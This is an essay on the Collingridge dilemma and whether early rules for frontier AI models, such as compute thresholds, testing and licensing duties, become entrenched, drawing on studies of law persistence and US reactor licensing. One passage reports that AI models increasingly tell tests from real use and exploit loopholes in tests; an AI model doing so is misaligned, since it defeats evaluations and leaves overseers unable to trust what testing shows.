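# The Collingridge dilemma and the persistence of early rules for frontier AI models

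## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and how does it apply to a rule?

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in controlling new technology. People can change a technology cheaply early in its life, when they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* and called it the "dilemma of control".

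Governments writing the first rules for advanced AI models are at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when they can still shape the technology but know rather little about its effects. Many of their rules require developers to test a model before releasing it or to publish information about it, and any such rule is partly a guess. Some of these guesses will turn out wrong and need correcting, which raises the question of whether a rule can become hard to change, as a technology can.

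### Too little knowledge, then too little control

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, lays out the argument in steps. To avoid a technology's harms, someone must know that it does or will do harm, and someone must be able to change it so that the harm stops. Collingridge argued that these two conditions are seldom met at once. Early on, nobody knows enough about the harm to justify intervening, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He called the early problem the prediction horn of the dilemma and the later one the control horn.

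Collingridge's own example is the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or what driving would do to social life. Today those effects are well known but hard to change.

In 1908, members of the British Parliament could see that cars raised dust and damaged roads, but they could not foresee smog. On 13 July, according to Hansard (1908), the official record of debates, one member raised the danger to public health from dust and the cost of maintaining main roads, which for some county councils had risen by as much as 60 per cent in six years. John Burns, the minister who answered, agreed that the cost had grown but could not say how much of the growth came from motor traffic. Hansard also records that a week later Harold Cox asked Burns to consider banning from public roads any vehicle able to exceed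 fifteen miles an hour on level ground.

### The remedy that most citations leave out

Popular accounts tend to describe the dilemma and leave out the rest of Collingridge's argument. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) describes it as the extreme difficulty of getting genies back into their bottles. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found a similar pattern in academic work. They reviewed research on "responsible innovation", a field that tries to bring public values into research early, and found that it often cites the dilemma but engages much less with the rest of the argument.

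The rest of Collingridge's book is mostly about a remedy. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people expose their errors, and he concluded that nobody can fully justify a decision about a young technology in advance. In standard decision theory, you list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and pick the option with the best expected result, but with a young technology you can't list all the outcomes. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance. Because he thought mistakes were inevitable, he advised choosing the option that is easiest to correct.

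A decision is *corrigible*, in Collingridge's sense, if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was mistaken, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can undo quickly and at little expense. (AI researchers use the word differently, for a system that lets people correct it.) Collingridge thought that making decisions that are easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control, and keeping options open all amounted to the same advice. He conceded that following it is usually expensive.

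We can draw four measures from Collingridge's argument. The first is how long it takes to discover an error and respond. The second is what he called control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once someone knows it is needed. Where nobody can estimate that cost beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less money. The third is sensitivity to error. An option is insensitive if a wrong choice, found and fixed promptly, leaves the final pay-off close to what the right choice would have given. The fourth is how many options remain open. An electricity system of many small power stations leaves planners more room to change course than one of a few giant plants, but it gives up economies of scale.

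Collingridge also listed several things that make a technology hard to correct. The best known is entrenchment, in which other technologies adapt to the first, so that changing it means changing them too. Competition between firms or countries narrows the choice of designs, because everyone races to improve the same one instead of exploring others. Experts can become dogmatic about a technology they have backed, especially where secrecy or weak scrutiny protects them from criticism. Large scale also slows correction. Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

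A subtler obstacle is the "hedging circle", which he described in energy planning. Planners think a shortage would be worse than a surplus, so they assume high growth in demand and build supply to match. Consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and demand grows as forecast. The forecast then looks right, and planners go on fearing a shortage more, without ever testing whether demand would have grown as much with less supply.

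### The rules in question

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that pays for training, in which an algorithm works through a huge dataset and adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to improve its outputs.

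*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Several laws set a *compute threshold*, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and impose a legal duty when a model's training compute exceeds it. Lawmakers use compute as a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for dangerous capability, which is what worries them but is hard to measure before a model exists.

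*Pre-deployment testing* means assessing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release. For example, a tester may check whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule this out and released their models with extra safeguards.

A *disclosure rule* requires a developer to publish or report information such as test results, a serious incident, or its *safety framework*. A safety framework is the document in which a developer explains which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, mostly without a law requiring it.

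*Licensing* goes further, because nobody may start the activity until an authority has approved it, as with nuclear reactors and new medicines. A testing duty works as a disclosure rule if the developer can decide to release the model once it has published the results, and as a licence if a regulator must accept the results first.

### A rule is a decision too

Collingridge's cases are mainly technologies, but he defined corrigibility for decisions, and adopting a rule is a decision. Lawmakers who adopt a rule early do so in much the same ignorance as the engineers. Collingridge came close to applying his idea to a rule when he discussed lead. In the 1930s one scientist, Kehoe, dominated research on environmental lead, and his findings came to determine the exposure limit in a safety standard, which was wrong.

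Cox's 1908 proposal to ban fast engines is a useful small case because it raises two separate questions: whether Parliament could have reversed the ban, and whether anyone could later have reversed the spread of cars. The proposal used a vehicle's top speed as a proxy for the harm, which was dust and road wear. Burns agreed that speed was one factor. But Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions* recounts that many witnesses before a Royal Commission on motor cars blamed the roads, and that the Commission concluded that a well-built road gives off far less dust than a poor one. The Commission wanted to abolish the 20 mph limit for light cars and set a 12 mph limit in towns, villages and other places that called for caution. A ban on fast engines would have been a poor way to deal with bad roads, and a burdensome one, since it would have affected every faster car in the country.

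The measures carry over to the rule with little strain:

| Measure | Asked of a technology | Asked of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time to discover an error | How long before anyone links car exhaust to smog? | How long before anyone notices that the rule covers the wrong models or misses the harm? |
| Cost of the remedy | What would new engines, fuels and roads cost? | What would it take to win a vote, retrain officials and redo compliance work? |
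| Sensitivity to error | How much damage does the technology do before the fix? | How much harm slips through, and how much useful work stops, before the fix? |
| Options kept open | Do alternatives to the car survive? | Can lawmakers still tighten, loosen or replace the rule? |

Rules differ on these measures. If a duty to publish a safety framework turns out to be useless, it wastes some staff time. A licensing rule that wrongly refuses a product can do more damage, which is hard to discover because a product that was never released leaves little evidence. Licensing can also produce something like a hedging circle. If officials examine only the models above a threshold, they find problems only there, which makes the threshold look well chosen.

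Rules differ from technologies in an important way, because physical infrastructure helps entrench a technology, while a legislature can quickly replace a rule once it agrees on new text. A rule could still persist because companies that have paid to comply would rather not see rivals spared the expense, officials know how to apply it, and other laws borrow its definitions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) describes how interests build up around a technology in use and then resist control of it. The same could happen with a rule, but whether this would be enough to protect a bad rule has to be determined case by case.

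A rule that is easy to correct is not always better, because whatever lets a legislature repair it easily also makes it easy to gut. A rule that is hard to change can also keep the technology correctable. For example, a duty to test before release preserves a point at which somebody can still stop the release, even if the particular tests are outdated. Someone who mainly fears that the technology will become hard to change may therefore accept some rigidity in the rule.

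Lawmakers have some standard ways to make a rule easier to correct. A *review clause* requires an authority to re-examine the rule by a set date but does not itself end the rule. A *sunset clause* ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Delegated power* lets an agency or an executive change details, such as the level of a threshold, without a new statute.

### What can become of a rule

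Take an imaginary statute that requires testing of every model above 10^26 FLOP. Six things can happen to it.

- **Repeal**: the legislature abolishes it.
- **Amendment**: the legislature, or an agency with delegated power, changes the text, perhaps by raising the threshold.
- **Drift**: the text stays the same while the world changes. Developers learn to get the same dangerous capability from less compute, and the statute no longer reaches models that its drafters meant to cover.
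- **Reinterpretation**: the text stays the same and officials or courts apply it differently, for example by counting computation that they used to leave out.
- **Survival with a good fit**: the statute goes on covering the right models, so nobody has much reason to touch it.
- **Entrenchment**: the statute no longer fits its purpose, and it stays because changing it costs too much.

These can overlap. Drift often makes a rule fit badly, and a legislature may amend a statute's details every year while leaving its outdated core unchanged.

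A rule is entrenched if it fits its purpose poorly and survives because it is hard to change. A rule's age proves neither condition, so measurements of how long statutes last cannot establish entrenchment on their own. The fairest purpose to judge a rule by is the one the lawmakers stated, since critics can always supply another that it fails. The best evidence that a rule survives because it is hard to change is a failed attempt at reform, or officials who admit the poor fit and explain why they cannot fix it. If nobody has noticed the poor fit, the rule has drifted rather than become entrenched, and the problem is the time it takes to discover an error. If those in power like the rule as it is, the disagreement is about its purpose.

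### How far the dilemma holds

Corrigibility costs money, and Croy argues that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring for it either. The errors that turn up may also be trivial, in which case the money spent on flexibility was wasted. Keeping options open has a similar flaw. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so only the number of desirable options matters, and recognising those in advance takes the foresight that Collingridge said we lack. Croy takes the milder position that knowledge comes in degrees (the electric car of 1990 was far more predictable than the car of 1908) and that developers should make sure some of the alternatives they pursue are corrigible.

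The objection seems to lose about half its force when applied to rules. Lawmakers know their own procedures, so they can say beforehand roughly what an amendment will require, whereas no engineer in 1908 could have estimated the cost of redesigning the car. But lawmakers can't know in advance how much harm a mistaken rule will do or permit while it lasts, so they still have to predict it.

Parson objects that industrial democracies have managed a good deal of technological risk, which the dilemma in its starkest form implies is impossible. He considers knowledge and control separately and identifies three types of risk for which the dilemma is less severe. In the first, the technology is new but the way it does harm is familiar, as when a new factory process emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Regulators tolerated millions of dirty cars before they began to clean them up, but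 they did catch up. In the second, knowledge is poor but control is strong. Nuclear power and civil aviation can fail in ways that are hard to calculate, but a limited number of competent organisations run them, engineers can add many layers of safety, and almost nobody opposes strict control in principle. The third is extreme risk from research itself, such as the early experiments with recombinant DNA, where funding bodies and a small community of scientists could pause the work to think. Parson admits that these last cases may have been lucky.

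Three other types have gone worse. In the first, scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in something already widely used, as with the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. In the second, the harm depends mostly on how people choose to use a versatile capability, as with smartphones. In the third, one name covers a loose, changing set of activities, so lawmakers draw a boundary in the wrong place and small technical advances get around it, as happened with clumsy bans on cloning and stem-cell research. Parson lists artificial intelligence among these weakly defined technologies.

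Parson was writing before the current generation of models, and rules for frontier models in a way address his complaint, because they apply to particular models from particular companies rather than to "AI" as a whole. This brings the problem closer to aviation, where operators are identifiable. But the harm still depends on what millions of users do with a general capability, and Parson already noted forceful resistance to calls for strict control of AI, while airline safety meets almost none. Frontier models therefore look like a case of poor knowledge and moderate control, and the knowledge half of Collingridge's worry applies to them in full.

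Parson's recommendations for such cases support applying the dilemma to rules as well as technologies. He argues that governments should be more willing to act before they know exactly which controls they want, and that because they would then be acting under greater uncertainty, they must be able to tighten, loosen or re-scope the controls as they learn. He would give more of that work to technically competent bodies, and he acknowledges that this shifts power from elected lawmakers to experts. Collingridge distrusted dogmatic experts and would probably have minded that shift more than Parson does.

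Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question three assumptions behind the dilemma: that a technology passes from an early phase to a late one, that useful knowledge means knowledge of consequences, and that somebody outside the process has the power to steer it. Collingridge is vague about what "early" and "late" mean, and they argue that modern research is so purposeful that one can examine its aims long before its consequences appear. This argument applies to some extent to frontier models, whose developers publish frameworks about dangers they expect from models they have yet to build. But Collingridge's assumptions fit rules better than technologies, because a rule has a date of adoption and an author with the power to change it.

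Liebert and Schmidt also warn that anyone who took Collingridge's criteria strictly might never develop a new technology again. Similarly, a legislature could be so afraid of lock-in that it adopts no binding rules.

Some scholars accused Collingridge of treating technology as a machine that society steers from outside. He answered in 1985 that the story of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Genus and Stirling accept more of this answer than those critics did, but they point out that he never explained who counts as affected by a technology, or how weaker groups could make themselves heard against powerful ones. The same questions determine who gets to call a rule a mistake. A company that finds a testing duty burdensome will object immediately and use lawyers to do it, while people whom the duty fails to protect may not know that it exists. Rules can therefore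 be corrected quickly but mostly in the company's favor.

They also worry that his preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems that call for large and urgent change. In his defense, they say that small steps can add up, but they concede that the tension remains.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call policymakers' version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

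The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's, except that the rule becomes hard to change rather than the technology. In Collingridge's version, early action is easy but ill-informed. The risk of entrenching a bad rule adds a reason to hesitate at the start. If early rules are easy to correct, the case for waiting is much weaker, because a government could act on a guess and fix it later. The source for the evidence dilemma does not consistently claim that early rules become entrenched. Its summary speaks of entrenching, while its introduction mentions only the risk of ineffective or harmful measures. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, adopts the stronger reading and proposes that public bodies review their arrangements every three or six months, though he has not tested the proposal.

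Collingridge also assumed that knowledge arrives with time, but the findings of Bengio and colleagues complicate that assumption. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They add that reliable testing became harder over the year before their report, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A testing rule depends on those results, and so does any assessment of whether the rule works. Even if lawmakers keep full power to amend the rule, they could take longer with each generation of models to learn that it needs amending.

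## How long do laws last, and what keeps them in place?

Lawmakers who know that a law needs amending may still leave it alone, but it is hard to measure how often this happens. If 80 per cent of a state's laws from 1950 are still in force, the reason may be that repeal is difficult or that voters today would pass the same laws again. To tell which, a researcher has to compare laws with similar proposals that failed.

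### Votes that could have gone either way

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then finishing his doctorate at Stanford, found such a comparison in close referendums. In his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), he calls the study the first systematic evidence of how persistent policy choices are. He traced the legal history of more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on since 1900, keeping only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50 per cent.

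His method is a *regression discontinuity design*. A measure that won 50.3 per cent of the vote and one that won 49.7 probably had much the same kind of support, and rain in a few counties might have swapped the results, but only the first became law. Across hundreds of votes this close, the winners and losers should be alike on average in everything except having won, so a large gap between them decades later must come from winning. To estimate that gap, the researcher plots the later outcome against the vote share, fits a line on each side of the threshold, and measures the jump between the two lines at the threshold.

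Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. At 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the measures that had barely passed were in place, against just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed. The 80 per cent figure alone would exaggerate the effect of the vote, since many of the failed measures had also become law by then.

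Many failed measures come back and pass within a few years or decades, but after that the gap between measures that initially passed and those that initially failed mostly stops closing. Freitas-Groff estimates the half-life of the effect at about 50 years, but he thinks this understates its persistence, because the decay is so much slower after the first few decades. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and referendums abroad, which cover shorter periods.

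Second attempts complicate any study of this kind. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that a district that narrowly rejects a spending measure may approve one two years later, so comparing districts long after the first vote can mix the effects of both votes. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) used the same design to study whether advocates of land preservation return to voters after a defeat and whether they then succeed. Many advocates in Freitas-Groff's referendums did return and succeed, as the early catching up shows.

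Freitas-Groff's main estimate allows for this, since a policy that passes on its second attempt counts as in place. He also estimated what a successful campaign achieves if nobody would otherwise have tried again, and got about 60 percentage points. To get that figure, he assumed that winning on the first attempt has the same effect as winning on the fifth, which he concedes is a strong assumption.

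### Attention fades after the vote

Freitas-Groff argues that a narrow vote in 1920 can still matter in 2020 because people stop thinking about the issue. A measure gets onto the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Afterwards interest falls back to its ordinary level, which for most policies is low. To reverse the result, somebody has to take the matter up again, and in most years nobody does. The result therefore stands, whether the measure passed or failed, and whatever voters would now prefer. Stanford's social science institute, IRISS, describes his model as one in which political interest varies over time.

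If he is right, policies that people keep caring about should persist less. Policies that directly affected more people, or drew more news coverage before the election cycle, were in fact somewhat less persistent. He found no sign that people changed their minds once a policy was in force, or that policies generated their own support. The policies that lasted were not just the trivial ones, since neither his own rating of a policy's impact nor official projections of its cost predicted how long the effect lasted. The pattern looked much the same across topics and the political spectrum.

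Neglect is milder than entrenchment. A neglected policy may be fairly easy to change, but nobody currently cares enough to make even a modest effort. The distinction matters in practice because a scandal or a determined campaigner can quickly end neglect, but changing a rule that powerful people are defending takes far more.

One limit of the study is that it relies on close votes, so its results may not apply to decisive ones. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) illustrates the problem with referendums on school spending. Narrow approval raises local house prices, but places that vote decisively either way seem to differ from places that split evenly, so the effect there could differ in size or even in sign. Freitas-Groff checked for this problem in states that require a supermajority, where a measure can lose with well over half the vote, and found similar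 but noisy results. He also simulated policies with more than 55 per cent support and found persistence about a quarter smaller at 100 years, because popular proposals tend to pass eventually anyway.

Another limit is that he recorded only whether a policy "or a version of it" was in place, not what the policy did, as he explained in an online reply to readers (zdgroff, 2023). He also saw hints that policies persist less where there is more room to negotiate. Proposals that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, and taxes show something similar. In these cases, he thought, whether a proposal first passes might have no effect on whether some weaker version eventually exists.

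Negotiability matters a good deal for rules on AI models. Voters in a referendum can only approve or reject a measure, whereas legislators can negotiate the numbers in a testing statute, including the threshold, the deadline and the fine. Freitas-Groff's results are decent evidence that a jurisdiction with a testing law will still have one in 20 years, but much weaker evidence that the threshold will be the same.

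### Programmes, orders and agency rules

Federal spending programmes look much less durable than state referendums. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 programmes that the US government established between 1971 and 2003. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, they found high rates of cuts, changes and eliminations, which were higher when control of Congress switched parties. Eliminations spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration.

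The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised their numbers in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing substantially, which compounds to between 34 and 40 per cent over the decade. Patashnik thinks people believe programmes last forever because they look at survivors such as Social Security and never see the ones that disappeared.

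The two studies count different things, so they may only appear to disagree. Berry and his co-authors counted a substantial change as an event, while Freitas-Groff would count the changed policy as still in place. Congress also has to revisit funding for many programmes in its budget, which gives their opponents a regular chance to act. Opponents of most referendum measures never get such a chance. So the contrast is at least consistent with the idea that attention drives change.

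Parts of a statute can be repealed or weakened while the rest stays in force. Scheffler (2024) examined the "ghosts" of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. The law is still in force, but Congress and the courts have removed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect. In 2019, for example, Congress abolished a tax on expensive employer health plans before anyone had paid it. Scheffler attributes these losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that helped the law pass also left parts of it vulnerable later. A researcher who coded the Act only as "in place" would miss these losses.

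Most executive orders are never formally revoked, even though a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. This suggests that legislative obstacles are not the main reason policies last. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. In *The Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, Thrower (2017) studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, using survival analysis to estimate how an order's chance of being revoked changes as it ages. Her results support a theory in which an order's lifespan depends on both its fixed characteristics and the changing political climate.

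*Executive action that lasts* (2024) extends that analysis to 2021 and adds that some orders are safer than others because implementing them requires the government to release, move, alter or designate its assets. Politics had less influence on whether presidents revoked these orders. Their results are also hard to reverse, even if the text is easy to revoke. For example, a later president can revoke an order that declassifies documents but cannot make readers forget what they read. Similarly, repealing a disclosure rule for AI developers would stop new reports but leave the old ones in circulation.

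Counting formal revocations, however, overstates how long orders continue to have any effect. Some orders stop operating without being revoked, because no procedure requires a president to revoke them first. Presidents also choose whether to call an order revoked, amended or superseded. Freitas-Groff adds that a low repeal rate doesn't show what an order achieved, because a later president might have issued the same one.

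Scholars disagree about how long agency rules, the regulations that officials write under a statute, tend to last. In the United States, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and then issue a final rule that courts can review. The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that this process had "ossified". In his account, courts demanded fuller justifications, presidents added reviews of costs and benefits, and Congress required further analyses. Agencies therefore took years to build a record that would survive a lawsuit, and became reluctant to start new rules. Because an agency must normally repeat the process to revise a rule, ossification would also keep outdated rules in place.

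Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim that rulemaking has ossified by measuring how many rules agencies issued and how long they took. In a 2010 article they studied rulemaking across federal agencies, and in 2012 they looked at the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990. They found that agencies still issued many rules, and fairly quickly, and judged the evidence for serious or widespread ossification to be mixed and rather weak.

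Their studies are evidence against the broad version of McGarity's thesis. But a count of finished rules leaves out those an agency never dared to begin, and it gives a change to a park's opening hours the same weight as a new limit on a toxic chemical. McGarity was mostly worried about expensive, contested rules on health and safety. A binding rule on testing frontier models would be one of these, so an average over all rules probably overstates how quickly an agency could revise it.

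### How a rule comes to resist change

Some rules survive because nobody tries to change them. Other mechanisms can protect a rule from people who do try, and several may operate at once.

Laws last partly because a change can be blocked at several points. An American bill normally has to pass the House and the Senate, where it often needs 60 of 100 votes, and then get the president's signature. Suppose a statute requires testing above 10^26 FLOP, and the House wants to raise the threshold to 10^27 while the Senate wants to lower it to 10^25. Each chamber prefers the current threshold to the other's proposal, so it stays at 10^26 even though both think it is wrong.

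Blocking points can't fully explain persistence, since executive orders face hardly any and mostly survive. Freitas-Groff also found that the requirements for getting a measure onto the ballot made little difference to his results. But programmes end more often after a change of party control, as one would expect if blocking points matter, because a new majority removes the people who were doing the blocking.

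Money already spent on compliance can turn a rule's opponents into its defenders. Imagine a testing rule that costs a company $10 million to prepare for and $1 million a year to follow. A better rule would cost $6 million to prepare for and $0.5 million a year to follow. Over ten years the first rule costs $20 million and the second $11 million, so at the outset the company would prefer the second. But once the government has adopted the first rule and the company has spent its $10 million, keeping that rule for the next ten years costs another $10 million, while switching costs $11 million. The company will now argue for the worse rule, because keeping it saves $1 million. It may argue harder if a new competitor would have to spend $10 million to prepare for the rule.

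In *Policy Persistence* (1995), Coate and Morris built a formal theory on a similar idea. In their model, a policy gives its beneficiaries a reason to act in ways that make it worth more to them, so they will later pay more to keep it. For example, a government might subsidise a crop to get farmers through a few bad years. The farmers buy machinery that is good only for that crop, and when the bad years end they need the subsidy more than they did at the start. Coate and Morris show that the result can be a "political failure", a sequence of policies that leaves some people worse off, and nobody better off, than an available alternative.

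Their paper presents a theory, and Freitas-Groff did not find that policies build their own support, which is some evidence against it. But I would be cautious about generalising from the voters he studied to companies.

 A handful of firms with expensive laboratories may behave quite differently from an electorate.

Officials also put work into a rule. An agency that receives test reports will write guidance, design a form and train its staff to read the answers. Later decisions follow earlier ones, because treating like cases alike is fair and saves work. The form might have a box for how well a model answers chemistry questions, but researchers may come to think that the greater danger lies in what a model does over several days with a laboratory's software. Staff can add a box for that, but they must first agree on what a good answer looks like and defend the change to companies that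 have just learned the old form. This can delay the new test by years even if no official opposes it.

People who earn their living from a rule also help keep it in place. A law that requires an outside audit creates work for auditors, who hire staff, form an association and send someone to the legislature whenever a committee discusses simplifying the audit. Each auditor could lose a good part of its income if the audit were simplified, while the cost of a useless audit is spread thinly over everybody else. The companies under the rule lobby too, and with more money. The auditors' lobbying is one example of how existing policies reshape the politics around them, and Béland's *Policy Feedback* surveys three decades of research on that subject.

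The health law shows how much timing matters, because nobody has come to depend on a provision that Congress repeals before it takes effect. A testing rule with a long delay before it took effect would be similarly vulnerable to repeal in its first years, and safer once auditors had clients.

### Increasing returns

An early choice can also become harder to abandon simply because others copy it. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur modeled this for competing technologies, where each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, and the same logic applies just as well to legal definitions.

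Suppose governments choose one after another, in random order, between two definitions of a frontier model, A and B. Half prefer A on its merits and half prefer B, and each values its favourite at three points more than the alternative. Each government that has already adopted a definition adds one point to its value, since companies can reuse their paperwork. At first, each government picks its favourite. But if A ever gets four adopters ahead, even governments that prefer B pick A, because its lead is worth four points and their preference only three. From then on, nobody picks B. One definition is certain to get far enough ahead eventually, and it may not be the better one.

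Paul David's 1985 example was the QWERTY keyboard, which he argued was an inferior design that the world had stuck with. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later attacked the evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was any better, and if they are right, the layout that survived was adequate. Similarly, a widely copied rule's popularity shows that it would be hard to abandon, but showing that the rule is bad takes separate evidence.

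Paul Pierson, a political scientist, argued in 2000 that politics is more prone to this kind of lock-in than markets are. Citizens can't easily switch legislatures the way customers can leave a firm with a poor product for a rival. Politicians also tend to think only as far as the next election, and the benefits of replacing a rule may arrive long after it. The people who design institutions often make them hard to change in order to bind their successors. Pierson's argument explains why a bad rule could last, but he didn't estimate how many do.

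### What should carry over to technical rules

Freitas-Groff had too few cases in any one field to say whether pollution rules, for instance, follow their own pattern, so anyone applying his findings to technical regulation has to argue from the mechanisms that keep laws in place.

Fading public attention should also help keep AI laws in place, but it will protect some parts more than others. AI is prominent now, and policies that hold the public's interest persist less. But few voters will ever have an opinion on how a statute counts training compute, so a law could attract noisy debate every year while its definitions go unexamined. Those who pay to comply are the most likely to read the definitions closely.

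The findings on federal programmes suggest that a law is most open to change in its first decade, especially after an election. The figure of 4 to 5 per cent a year is evidence against assuming that early rules become fixed at once. But it isn't a sound forecast for rules that impose duties on companies, because they don't come up for funding the way grant programmes do.

Increasing returns probably apply more strongly to technical rules than to most others, because definitions, test methods and reporting formats become more valuable when everyone uses the same ones. It is harder to predict whether past spending on compliance also helps keep rules in place. A company that has built a laboratory around one required test has a strong reason to defend that test, but a company that has to rebuild its tests for each new model has less reason to do so, because most of its earlier spending is already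 worthless.

The measure of success in these studies carries over least well to AI rules. They all measure whether a law, programme or order still exists, but a law can exist without doing much. The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 through 2025, while prices rose by about half. A study of legal texts would count the law as having fully persisted for those sixteen years, even though the wage lost about a third of its value. Technology can make a rule ineffective in the same way, and much faster. Freitas-Groff, again writing as zdgroff, warned that a policy's impact might end decades before the policy does, and named transformative AI as a possible cause.

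In his data, states often repealed policies that had arguably become obsolete, and excluding those policies made the estimated persistence larger. But repealing an obsolete law is easier than updating it so that it works again. Someone who benefits from a rule's decline doesn't need to win a vote for repeal, because they can block the update instead. For example, if a developer's models have fallen below a threshold that once covered them, its allies need to stop the update in only one chamber.

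## What became of early licensing rules for reactors, aircraft, drugs and medical devices?

US law requires federal approval to run a power reactor, sell a new type of aircraft, or market a new drug or a high-risk medical device. Congress created the oldest of these requirements in 1926 and the newest in 1976, and all four are still in force. But the tests applicants must pass have changed several times, sometimes within months of a scandal and sometimes only after decades of complaint.

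### Reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1956 the Commission issued regulations, known as Part 50, that required a company to get one approval to build a plant and another to run it. This suited a technology still in development, because the Commission could approve a preliminary design, let the builder settle the details during construction, and check the result before the plant started.

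Splitting the decision made sense only while companies could afford a late refusal. By the 1970s utilities were building far larger plants, and a company could spend billions before learning whether it could operate one. The notorious case was the Shoreham plant on Long Island, on which its owner spent about $6 billion. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing in 1975, demanded much fuller emergency plans. The local county refused to take part in one, and Shoreham never went into commercial operation.

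In 1989, 35 years after the Act, the NRC added a combined licence, known as Part 52. A company could now settle the design and the site first, then get permission to build and run the plant in one decision, subject to checks that it had built what it promised. But utilities had stopped ordering reactors, and the NRC issued no combined licence until 2012. The two reactors it covered, at Vogtle in Georgia, started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, so it took the NRC 34 years to see the new process through to a working plant.

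The rules also assumed a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Nearly all American power reactors are of this type, and the NRC (2026) describes Part 50 as built around it. A 1974 rule on emergency cooling, for example, specified the fuel it covered as uranium oxide pellets in tubes of an alloy called zircaloy. The NRC later added one more alloy, and utilities that wanted to use any other alloy had to apply for exemptions. A reactor cooled by liquid sodium or helium would presumably require even more paperwork.

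The NRC knew that other designs were coming and published a policy statement on advanced reactors in 1986, but it had hardly any applicants and so little pressure to rewrite the rules. In 2019 Congress ordered it to create a route that would work for any type of reactor. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes the result, Part 53, as the product of nearly six years of rulemaking, with dozens of public meetings. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, which the NRC points out was well ahead of Congress's deadline.

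Under Part 53, the applicant begins with a *probabilistic risk assessment*, which lists the accidents a design could have and estimates how likely and how bad each would be. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), such assessments mostly supplement the older rules, but under Part 53 they determine which equipment counts as safety-critical and how much emergency planning a plant needs. Applicants also propose their own risk measures. The rule is therefore much less tied to any one design, but regulators rely more on the applicant's model of what could go wrong, which is least developed for designs that nobody has run.

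Part 53 is also optional. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) stresses that the older routes remain open. After seventy years, the NRC therefore has three ways to license a reactor.

### The 2025 order and its deadlines

The White House then tried to speed up reactor licensing with *Executive Order 14300*, signed on 23 May 2025. In it, the White House complains that the country authorised 133 since-completed reactors between 1954 and 1978, a pace it never matched again. Slower growth in electricity demand and runaway construction costs contributed heavily to the slowdown, so the count is poor evidence about the rules. The order gave the NRC nine months to propose a revision of all its regulations and 18 months to finish, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

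Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) reports that the NRC published its main proposal on reactor licensing on 16 July 2026, almost five months late, and planned the final version for 26 February 2027, three months after the deadline. By September the NRC had completed several rules on subjects such as fees, hearings and foreign ownership, but it had not yet finished the rules containing most of the engineering.

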